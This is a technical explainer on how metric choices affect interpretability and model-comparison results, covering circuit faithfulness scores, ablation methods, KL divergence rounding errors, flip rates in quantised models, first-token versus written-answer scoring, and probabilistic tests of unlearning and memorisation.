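When several heads contribute to the same behaviour, a threshold metric may miss them all. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) measured how far each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and in five models that differ in their random seeds, could shift the logit difference towards the answer of another prompt. In each of the five models, no single head produced more than 48% of the full shift, but one pair produced more than 90%. If the two prompts have equal and opposite logit differences, the answer flips at 50% of the full shift. Testing one head at a time for whether the answer flips would therefore have found no heads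 in these five models on a typical prompt.

This suggests the following order, which largely matches Heimersheim and Nanda's advice:

1. **Explore with a continuous metric.** Score every component by logit difference, using prompts on which the model clearly distinguishes the right answer from the foil. Look at both ends of the ranking. *The price of knowing how a network computes* kept the 14 heads of GPT-2 small with the largest shifts towards the other prompt's answer, and neither negative name mover is among them.
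2. **Inspect both answers separately.** For each component that stands out, check whether the right answer's logit rose or the foil's fell. Because logits have no fixed zero, measure both against the average logit of the vocabulary, or use log-probabilities. If the two answers' combined probability has collapsed, the patch has probably broken the model.
3. **Confirm with accuracy.** Patch all the components found so far at the same time, on prompts not used in the search, and count how often the right answer beats the foil and how often it ranks first in the whole vocabulary. If the average logit difference has recovered but the right answer still often loses to the foil, a few prompts probably account for most of the average. If it beats the foil but rarely ranks first, the components choose between the names but don't make the model write one.

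## Scoring how well a circuit reproduces the model

Researchers group the components that seem to produce a behaviour into a circuit, then check whether the circuit can produce it without the rest of the model. They run the model on a prompt, replace the activations of everything outside the circuit, and compare the output with the unmodified model's output. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two outputs match.

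### What the percentages mean

On the John-and-Mary task (indirect object identification), the usual score is the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = 100% × circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference

If the right name's logit is 4 higher than the foil's in the full model and 3 higher in the circuit, the score is 75%. A score of 100% means the two differences are equal. A score below 0% means the circuit gives the foil a higher logit than the right name. A score above 100% means the difference is larger in the circuit than in the model, perhaps because the circuit leaves out heads that lower the right name's logit. A higher score isn't always better, since a circuit at 130% is as far from the model as one at 70%.

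These readings assume that the full model gets the answer right. As with patching scores, a negative denominator reverses the sign.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use a second formula with the same form as the patching score, in which the full model's result on a corrupted prompt is the baseline:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

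Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the full model, −3.0 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's gives a score of 50%. Subtracting the corrupted-prompt baseline from both before dividing gives 75%. An empty circuit, with every activation taken from the corrupted prompt, scores −100% with the first formula and 0% with the second. The two formulas agree when the baseline is zero, so a reader needs to know the baseline before comparing scores from different papers.

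### The replacement method also changes the score

A faithfulness score depends on both the metric and how researchers replace the activations outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when replacing activations, and finds that no two of seven earlier circuit studies made all six the same way.

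Researchers can replace a component's activations with zeros, activations from one other prompt (resampling) or an average over many prompts (mean replacement). They can replace the component's whole output or only what it sends to particular later components, which treats each connection, or edge, separately. They also decide whether a head in the circuit keeps its activations at every token or only at the tokens where it is supposed to matter.

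Wang and colleagues reported that their John-and-Mary circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. They replaced whole outputs with averages and distinguished between token positions. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and the metric and changed the method:

- Replacing edges instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. With separate token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version matches the original description of the circuit best.
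- Resampling gave lower scores than averages did.
- Ignoring token positions also lowered the score.
- Averaging over more prompts to compute the replacement values raised it.

The replacement method affects what counts as the task. Replacing activations with their averages over prompts with other names removes the information about which name is right, but keeps the information that some name should come next. Replacing them with zeros removes both, so a circuit that passes the test with zeros must include the components that make the model produce a name at all.

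Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method, using a tiny transformer compiled from a program so that its workings were known exactly. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys this information, so under that method the edge belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the value with the one from another prompt, which leaves the information intact because positions are the same in every prompt, so under that method the edge can be left out.

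The method of replacing activations can also change the score a useless circuit would get. In a test of whether Pythia-2.8B knows which of three sports an athlete plays, replacing all the model's activations with averages gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling gave 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport.

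### The order of averaging

Faithfulness for a set of prompts can be a ratio of averages or an average of ratios. Suppose a circuit gives these results on two prompts:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 500% |
| Average | 2.1 | 2.0 | 95% or 288% |

Dividing the average differences gives 2.0 / 2.1, or 95%, while averaging the two percentages gives 288%. The second prompt dominates the average of percentages because the full model hardly prefers either name there, so the formula divides by 0.2. Yet in logits, the circuit is slightly closer to the model on this prompt (0.8 away) than on the first (1.0 away).

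Wang and colleagues' 87% is a ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging each prompt's percentage instead gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. The scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and several outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that the average may partly result from very high and very low scores balancing out.

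Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation harmless. They studied how models choose between singular and plural verbs, using the difference in probability between the right and wrong verb forms. A few scores were extreme even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. One prompt's score was 2,000 percentage points away from a perfect 100%, while most prompts with the same sentence pattern scored close to 100%. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges was only 27 points off, but adding more edges raised the error to about 8,000 points.

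The extreme scores mostly came from prompts on which the full model's own difference was near zero. Before division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others, which is good evidence that division causes the worst outliers. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio of averages, which gives little weight to prompts where the model's difference is near zero. The ratio of averages also fits the usual discovery methods, which choose edges by averaging each edge's importance over all prompts.

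The ratio of averages can still hide mismatches. If the full model's difference is 3 logits on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 1 on one and 5 on the other, both ways of averaging give 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. The average absolute gap between the circuit's difference and the model's would show the mismatch, since it is 2 logits here. It doesn't divide by the model's difference, so prompts where that difference is near zero can't inflate it.

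### Choosing between two circuits

Researchers also use faithfulness to decide which of several circuits to keep. Geng and colleagues tested how often this leads them to the worse one. They ran four automated discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks in small language models, including the John-and-Mary task, and made all the circuits for a task the same size. They then compared pairs of circuits found by the same method in two ways:

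1. On 100 prompts, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's. Lower is better.
2. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including when the model was wrong. (On the task of continuing a year, they counted correct answers instead.)

With resampling, KL divergence gave the better score to the circuit that matched fewer of the model's answers in 13.2% of pairs for the discovery method Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. A score unrelated to the answers would do so in about half of the pairs that aren't tied.

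The appendices report the same test for logit difference and probability difference. These are the shares of misranked pairs, with the four discovery methods combined:

| Replacement used for the score | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |

Changing the metric moves the rate by at most about 3 percentage points, while changing from resampling to zeros raises it by more than 20. Part of that rise comes from the test itself. The researchers always used resampling when they counted matching answers, so a score based on zeros was being used to predict behaviour under a different method.

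In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%), all three metrics gave the better score to the circuit that did worse on answers, so agreement among the metrics didn't guarantee the right choice.

#### When one metric does much worse

Although the totals are similar, the results differ widely between tasks. On ten artificial tasks with known circuits, logit difference misranked 21.7% of the discovered pairs under resampling, compared with 8.7% for KL divergence and 7.4% for probability difference. These tasks have between 11 and 64 possible answers, and the logit difference was the right answer's logit minus the average logit of all the others. That average may be far below the logit of the strongest wrong answer. If the right answer has a logit of 5, one wrong answer has 6 and nine others have −10, the difference is 13.4 even though the circuit's answer is wrong.

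Probability difference did worst on a task of completing a Python function's documentation. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made 150 variants of a published circuit by swapping some of its edges for others. Probability difference misranked 53% of the pairs of variants under resampling, while KL divergence and logit difference each misranked about 6%.

A likely reason is that the metric gives broken circuits better scores when most answers are wrong. It is the probability of the right variable name minus the total probability of the wrong ones. A circuit that gives the right name 0.30 and the wrong ones 0.45 scores −0.15. A damaged circuit that puts almost all its probability on unrelated words might give them 0.01 and 0.03, for a better score of −0.02. The published circuit matched the full model's answers on only 34% of prompts, so negative scores were probably common.

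#### Is the standard itself the problem?

The count of matching answers is a threshold metric, so both measurements can be correct when one circuit is closer to the model than another in KL divergence but matches fewer of the model's answers.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that what matters is whether following the faithfulness score leads researchers to choose circuits that behave noticeably worse. They also show that the standard tracks damage to known circuits. On the ten artificial tasks, the known circuits matched the full model's answers on at least 97% of tests, and that share generally fell as the researchers replaced more of the circuits' edges.

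By their own numbers, the losses usually seem small under resampling. In half of the 959 misranked pairs from the language-model tasks, the chosen circuit matched at most 0.67 percentage points fewer answers than the other. Most tests ran each circuit 300 times (100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations), so 0.67 points is about two answers. The loss was 5 points or more in only 36 of the pairs. Many of the small reversals could be chance, especially since the two measurements used different prompts. When zeros replaced the activations, the loss was at least 5 points in 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs, so the reply is stronger there.

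#### Restoring signals from the full model

The researchers attribute many of the misrankings to the replaced activations. Components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and during the test this input comes from another prompt, an average or zeros. A circuit may get a good score because it tolerates these unusual inputs, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the replaced signals to the values the full model had computed for the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals and used new prompts to check any that worked. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made KL divergence favour the circuit that had originally matched more answers. For 60 pairs,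 restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

This shows that the ranking is sensitive to a few signals from outside the circuits. It is weaker evidence that those signals caused the original mistake. If each selection had an independent 10% chance of reversing the order, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. The real attempts weren't independent, and a success had to hold on new prompts, but the researchers ran no random controls. Repeating the search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoring signals reverses a correct order.

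The test doesn't settle the objection about thresholds either. In the 50 cases that used resampling, the researchers used the same kind of replaced input to measure both KL divergence and matching answers, so any difference between the two must come at least partly from the metrics or the prompts.

### Rounding errors in small KL scores

Some discovery methods score each edge by replacing only that edge and measuring the KL divergence from the model's normal output. Most edges hardly matter, so most scores are tiny, and ordinary computer arithmetic isn't always precise enough to calculate them accurately.

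The difficulty is that KL divergence shrinks with the square of a change in the logits. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and replacing an edge changes their logit difference by 0.001. The KL divergence is the sum of one term per token:

−0.0002499375 + 0.0002500625 = 0.000000125

The two terms almost cancel. A 32-bit number near 0.7, the size of the log-probabilities here, can be off by about 0.00000003, which is a quarter of the result. If the change in the logit difference were ten times smaller, the KL divergence would be a hundred times smaller, and the rounding error would be much larger than the KL divergence itself. Rounding can even make the computed score negative, although a true KL divergence never is. Logit difference has less of this problem because it shrinks only in proportion to the change.

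In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting errors in a widely used circuit-discovery program. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off. They also checked how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges the program identified correctly.

| Task and model | Precision | Wrong scores | Top 1,000 edges identified |
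|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | 32-bit | 19.3% | 100% |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | 16-bit | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 32-bit | 45.8% | 100% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 16-bit | 6.8% | 69.8% |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 medium | 32-bit | 58.8% | 100% |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 medium | 16-bit | 81.1% | 37.5% |

At 32-bit precision, the errors affect scores below about 0.000001, so they should rarely change which edges a researcher considers important. At 16-bit precision, they can change the circuit. The share of wrong scores is a poor predictor of how much the circuit changes, since the later-year task has few wrong scores at 16 bits but loses 30% of its top edges. GPT-2 medium does worse than GPT-2 small because its scores are smaller, which suggests the problem could grow with model size.

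Yang and colleagues eliminated the wrong scores almost completely by calculating the divergence directly from the logits, with a formula that only adds terms that can't be negative. Setting negative scores to zero isn't enough, because many wrong scores are positive. Converting stored log-probabilities to a more precise format doesn't help either, because they already contain the rounding errors.

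KL divergence can also fail when probabilities are very small. Wu and colleagues got infinite KL divergences for Pythia-160M because the computer had rounded some probabilities down to zero. They used logit or probability differences for their main results instead.

### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

A circuit can score close to 100% and still behave differently from the model on prompts the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four circuits for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. They used averages as replacements and recorded which of the two names had the higher logit.

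| Circuit | Faithfulness | Model's correct answers reproduced | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' manual circuit | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 116.7% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 98.7% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 148.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. These circuits therefore answer correctly on most of the prompts where the model fails. This barely affects average scores because errors are rare. In one of the study's test sets, the model was wrong on 225 of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced every correct answer and no errors would still agree with it 99.1% of the time.

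The EAP-IG circuit reproduced the most errors, but it has 6,498 edges, while the ACDC circuit has 402. The comparison therefore doesn't show that EAP-IG is the better method for explaining errors.

The rarity of errors during discovery only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but the share of correct answers reproduced fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On science questions that Gemma-2 answered wrongly 38% of the time during discovery, a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and 54.4% of the errors.

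Errors may also be harder to reproduce because the model's top two choices are closer together on them, so a small disturbance can flip the answer. The researchers therefore compared errors with correct answers on which the top two choices were equally close. On some science questions, this removed the gap between errors and correct answers. One Llama-3.1 circuit reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. The gap remained for every John-and-Mary circuit in the table.

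The researchers searched for useful combinations of a head and a token position and added 63 of them to the manual circuit. On new prompts, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar size did worse, and so did shifting the logits towards the wrong name. These controls make it likely that the added heads carry information about why the model makes particular mistakes.

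On the Python task, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's errors. Using averages, a manual circuit scored 101.7% and reproduced 77.1% of correct answers but only 35.8% of errors. An EAP-IG circuit scored 65.1% and reproduced 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of errors. Someone studying the model's mistakes would therefore prefer the EAP-IG circuit, even though the manual circuit would be preferable for studying how the model completes the task.

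### What a high score establishes

A circuit with a faithfulness score close to 100% is sufficient in a limited sense. On average over the test prompts, it reproduces the chosen metric when a particular kind of signal replaces everything outside the circuit. This is useful evidence if the circuit is small, but the full model scores 100% by definition, and a circuit containing most of its edges would probably come close.

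More than one circuit can be sufficient for the same task. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, 30 runs of EAP-IG on the John-and-Mary task, each with different prompts, produced 30 different circuits of the same size. On average they matched the full model's answers 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the published circuit. The circuits may share many edges, but we can't tell from the high scores which of the differing edges the model normally relies on. Geng and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

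A circuit's score is also weak evidence of how well it works on prompts with different wording. Wu and colleagues found separate circuits for individual prompts about singular and plural verbs in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups by sentence pattern, with almost no overlap between the groups. In one test, they used the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones on this second prompt. The prompt's own circuit reduced that lead to 0.07, and the circuit from the first prompt gave the wrong forms a lead of 0.22.

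## Comparing two models

A second model, like a circuit, can match a model's average score without reproducing its individual answers. When developers compare models, they need different metrics to decide whether a compressed version can replace the original, whether further training has improved a model, and whether a text they tried to remove is still there.

### Original against compressed model

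Compression lets a model run with less memory or computation. The most common method, quantisation, stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16. Developers usually cite nearly unchanged benchmark accuracy as evidence that nothing important was lost.

Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, 50 of those answers turn wrong and 50 wrong answers turn right. Accuracy is still 60%, but 10% of the outcomes have changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips:

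change in accuracy = (gains − losses) / questions

flip rate = (gains + losses) / questions

The flip rate between two models with equal accuracy can be low or high. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculate that if two models both score 60%, the share of questions both answer correctly can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

Dutta and colleagues compressed several models and compared each one with its 16-bit original. These are some of the clearest cases:

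| Compressed model | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b chat, 4-bit | PIQA | 0.00 | 6.1% |
| Llama2-70b chat, 4-bit | WinoGrande | 0.00 | 5.8% |
| Llama2-70b chat, 4-bit | MMLU | −0.78 | 5.7% |
| Cohere-r-plus, 8-bit | GSM8K | 0.00 | 12.4% |

PIQA has 1,838 questions, so in the first row 56 answers turned wrong and 56 turned right. Milder compression causes fewer flips but doesn't eliminate them. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports results for 8-bit versions of three small models on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points, yet 948 to 1,240 answers flipped in each direction.

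Dutta and colleagues attribute the large number of wrong answers that become right to the gap in probability between a model's top two options. On MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when Llama2-70b was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. The 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The paper's figures imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the one-third expected by chance on four-option questions, probably because the right option was often the runner-up.

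Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them raises the MMLU figure for Llama2-70b from 5.7% to 8.1%, and the paper's appendix uses the term "flips" for this larger number too. Flip rates from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

#### Do flips mean the model got worse?

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should imitate the original, so flips are a warning even when accuracy stays the same. As evidence that flips matter to users, they had GPT-4 grade answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation tasks. Llama2-70b scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23.

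This evidence is weaker than it looks. All six comparisons use the same baseline score, so if the original model scored high by chance, every compressed version would look worse. One compressed version of Llama2-13b scored 0.35 higher than its original, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain part of the larger model's losses.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, object that flips also happen when nobody has compressed anything. They ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions, then ran the same model again, with different software and on different chips. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the outcomes flipped, because rounding errors build up differently from run to run. They also found two compressed versions with similar flip rates but different effects on accuracy. The counts in the table follow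 from their percentages:

| Version | Flips | Turned wrong | Turned right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 1.31% | about 160 | about 170 | +0.02 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.71% | about 1,100 | about 1,110 | +0.04 |
| 8-bit attention and its stored values | 9.03% | about 1,240 | about 1,040 | −0.79 |

Kübler and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. In the last row, about 54% of some 2,280 flips were losses. An imbalance that large would happen by chance about twice in 100,000 comparisons, so the model almost certainly got worse. The row above it shows no sign of a drop in accuracy, but a rule that rejects any model with more than 5% flips would reject both models.

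The flip rate still matters, because a given drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of a worse model when fewer answers flip. Suppose a compressed model scores 2 points lower on 1,000 questions. If 20 answers turned wrong and none turned right, the probability of a result this bad by chance is about one in a million. If 140 turned wrong and 120 turned right, the probability is about 12%.

#### Does KL divergence predict the damage?

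People choosing between compressed models often use KL divergence instead of counting flips because it doesn't require an answer key. On MMLU, KL divergence ranked Dutta and colleagues' compressed models in almost the same order as flips did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, though a metric that tracks flips doesn't necessarily track accuracy.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested this on 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. They compared each version's KL divergence from the original with its average benchmark score:

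| Rank correlation of KL divergence with | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| Score, all versions | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Score, versions closest to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Number of flips, versions closest to the original | +0.94 | +0.55 |

KL divergence identified badly damaged models but didn't help users choose among the good ones, which is the choice most of them face. It measured how many outcomes changed, while the score also depends on whether each change was for better or worse.

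The collapse in the second row partly results from the study's design. Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the "closest" group at a level where the correlation was not significant. They got similar results when they instead kept versions with at least 99% of the original's score, but those models have almost equal scores, which no metric could rank reliably. With 16 to 22 models in each group, a modest correlation could easily be missed. The correlation with flips is better supported, at least for Qwen.

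Perplexity has a different weakness. It depends on an average over tokens, so it can stay the same when compression raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. Dutta and colleagues tried to demonstrate this by adding random noise to a model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 in every test, even when the noise made the model's top token wrong far more often. That can't be right if the softmax rescales the noisy probabilities to sum to 1, because the noise then raises the average loss by as much as it raises the KL divergence. The mildest noise gave a KL divergence of 0.20, which should have increased perplexity to about 7.0. They probably calculated perplexity without rescaling the probabilities. An average can still hide changes in a model's predictions, but this experiment doesn't support that point.

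#### Comparing numbers from different reports

Total variation is another measure of the distance between two output distributions. It is half the sum, over all tokens, of the absolute differences in probability. If one model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Rome" 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models on five collections of text. The share of positions at which the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. When KL divergence was small, this share grew roughly with its square root, but the multiplier varied fourfold between models and texts.

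Much of that variation comes from averaging. Suppose a compressed model has a KL divergence of 0.01 at each of 100 positions in one text. In another text, it has 0.25 at four positions and 0 at the other 96. The mean is 0.01 in both. But if the chance of a changed token at each position is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, the first text should have five times as many changes, because 100 × 0.1 is 10 and 4 × 0.5 is 2.

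Within one model and one text, KL divergence almost always put compressed versions in the right order. Felicio then compared pairs of compressed versions from different models on different texts, where the two versions' rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. KL divergence put 11% of those pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1% for total variation.

Counting changes in the top token does not measure whether answers are right. Felicio reports that two methods of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same share of changed top tokens on math word problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

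Conclusions also depend on where researchers measure the distance. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) report that a 4-bit version of Teuken-7B had a total variation of 0.56, yet its accuracy on PIQA fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, with 4.84% flips. They measured total variation over the whole vocabulary immediately after the prompt but scored accuracy on the full text of each answer. A model can change its preferred first words a great deal and still prefer the same one of two listed answers. The 0.56 is therefore weak evidence that the model became less reliable on this test.

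#### Showing that two models are equivalent

Finding no significant loss doesn't prove that there is none, because the test may simply have been too small. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends choosing a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and testing whether the difference is smaller than that. For an 80% chance of success when the models really are equally accurate, the number of questions needed is about

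6.2 × flip rate / margin²

With 10% flips and a margin of 0.02, reliably establishing equivalence takes about 1,550 questions. The opening example has only 1,000, so it is too small, even though the two models have identical accuracy.

Singh also compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. Across five runs on 1,000 math problems, GPTQ averaged 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. Only GPTQ was correct in 9.12% of outcomes, and only AWQ in 8.54%. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and changing that sample reversed which method scored higher. This reversal occurred in five of eight combinations of model and test, so a lead this small is a poor reason to choose either method.

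| What the developer wants to know | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Did the compressed model become less accurate? | Gains and losses on the same questions, with McNemar's test |
| Is it as accurate to within a chosen margin? | An equivalence test, with enough questions for the flip rate |
| Will users get the same answers? | The share of all answers that changed, compared with a rerun of the original |
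| How far did the output move, without an answer key? | KL divergence on one text, or total variation when the texts differ |

### Base against instruction-tuned model

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow requests, which also changes how it begins its answers. Researchers can take either model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers or from the text it writes, and the choice of method can change which model does better.

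#### The case for token probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that asking a model about language tests both its knowledge of the language and its ability to handle the question. To test whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", or quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model might pass the first test and fail the second because it has trouble with the question.

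Hu and Levy compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with three ways of asking the model a question, using six models. The tasks were predicting words, choosing between sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and recognising grammatical sentences. Direct measurement generally did as well as asking, or better. The two approaches agreed less as the question became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

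This is a good argument against relying on questions alone, but it doesn't show how well a probability predicts what the model will write. Hu and Levy varied what they asked the model, but they didn't compare probabilities with written answers. They also scored the responses to their questions by probability, for instance by comparing "Yes" with "No".

#### The case for written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models the MMLU questions and told them to reply with a single letter. For each question, they compared the most probable letter at the first token with the choice in the model's written answer.

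| Model | Readings disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7b | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama2 70b | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama2 13b | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama2 7b | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

The first-token reading can differ from the answer a model writes when the model doesn't start with a letter. Suppose it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "C" 0.04 and "A" 0.02 as the first token. The first-token reading is "C", the most probable letter. But the model will probably write "Sure, the answer is" first, and "A" may then be far more probable than "C". The first-token reading therefore depends on small differences in probability between letters the model was unlikely to start with.

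All six models in this study keep the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them change with the reading. Llama2 13b trails Mistral 7b v0.1 by 4.4 points in written answers and by 11.0 points in first tokens. A change that large could reverse the order of Llama2 13b and some other model. For example, a base model that scored 44% on both readings would rank above Llama2 13b on first tokens and below it on written answers.

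The first-token reading and the written answer disagreed more often on survey questions about public issues, reaching 66.2% for Llama2 7b. Refusals caused much of this, because the model declined to answer in words while the first-token reading still yielded an option. A sample reply of "Answer: C" in the instructions also skewed the first-token reading, which was "C" about 85% of the time for Llama2 70b. The written answers were spread more evenly.

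*Look at the Text* (2024), a later study of how such models respond to changes in the prompt, found that written answers were more robust than first-token probabilities, though the two were about equally robust where they agreed. Robust answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a model that refuses every question is perfectly consistent.

#### Errors in reading the text

A program or a person has to decide what a written answer means. On the survey questions, simple text matching identified only 55% of answers correctly, so Wang and colleagues trained a classifier, which reached 99%. In a small test of one model on math problems, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer, and accuracy on the same outputs went from 23.2% to 56.6%.

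Nikolić and colleagues ran into a similar problem on MMLU in 2026. Qwen3.6 began to reason when the prompt asked for only a letter, so the scoring program often found no answer and marked the response wrong. They judged by inspection that the model could generally answer correctly. A low score on written answers can therefore reflect a formatting problem, just as a low first-token score can.

#### Which reading to use

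Token probabilities are better for measuring what a base model has learned, since it may respond to a question by writing more questions. If the goal is to measure what users of a chatbot will see, it is better to score the written answers. A refusal is a failure for a user who needs help, even if the chatbot gave the correct answer's letter the highest probability.

Neither study compared a base model with its own instruction-tuned version. A fair comparison would apply both readings to both models. If tuning improves only the written score, the model may mainly have learned to answer in the expected form. If both scores improve, that is better evidence that the model gained knowledge, especially if the improvement appears when scoring the full text of the options as well as their letters.

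### Before against after removal

Developers sometimes try to remove a fact or passage from a trained model, for instance because it is private or copyrighted. Researchers call this unlearning. A test of whether unlearning worked can give the wrong result if it measures only the model's top answer.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.90, and a developer tries to make it forget this. Afterwards the model gives "Lyon" 0.50 and "Paris" 0.45. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the model never answers "Paris", so accuracy falls from 1 to 0 and by that metric the removal looks complete. The log-probability of "Paris" falls only from −0.11 to −0.80. Many chatbots sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and this one would still say "Paris" 45% of the time.

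*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) argues for evaluating the distribution of a model's outputs instead of a single greedy answer.

#### Two passages of 50 tokens

The same problem affects tests for memorised text. The usual test gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace this yes-or-no result with the probability that the model produces the passage when it samples. They report that this requires no extra computation and gives more detailed information about the risk that a model will reproduce its training data.

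The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model gives every token in passage A a probability of 0.9. In passage B, it gives 49 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining token 0.4, while giving a different token 0.5 at that position.

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding reproduces it | yes | no |
| Tokens that rank first | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
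| Log-probability of the passage | −5.27 | −1.41 |
| Chance that one sample reproduces it | 0.9^50 = 0.5% | 0.99^49 × 0.4 = 24% |

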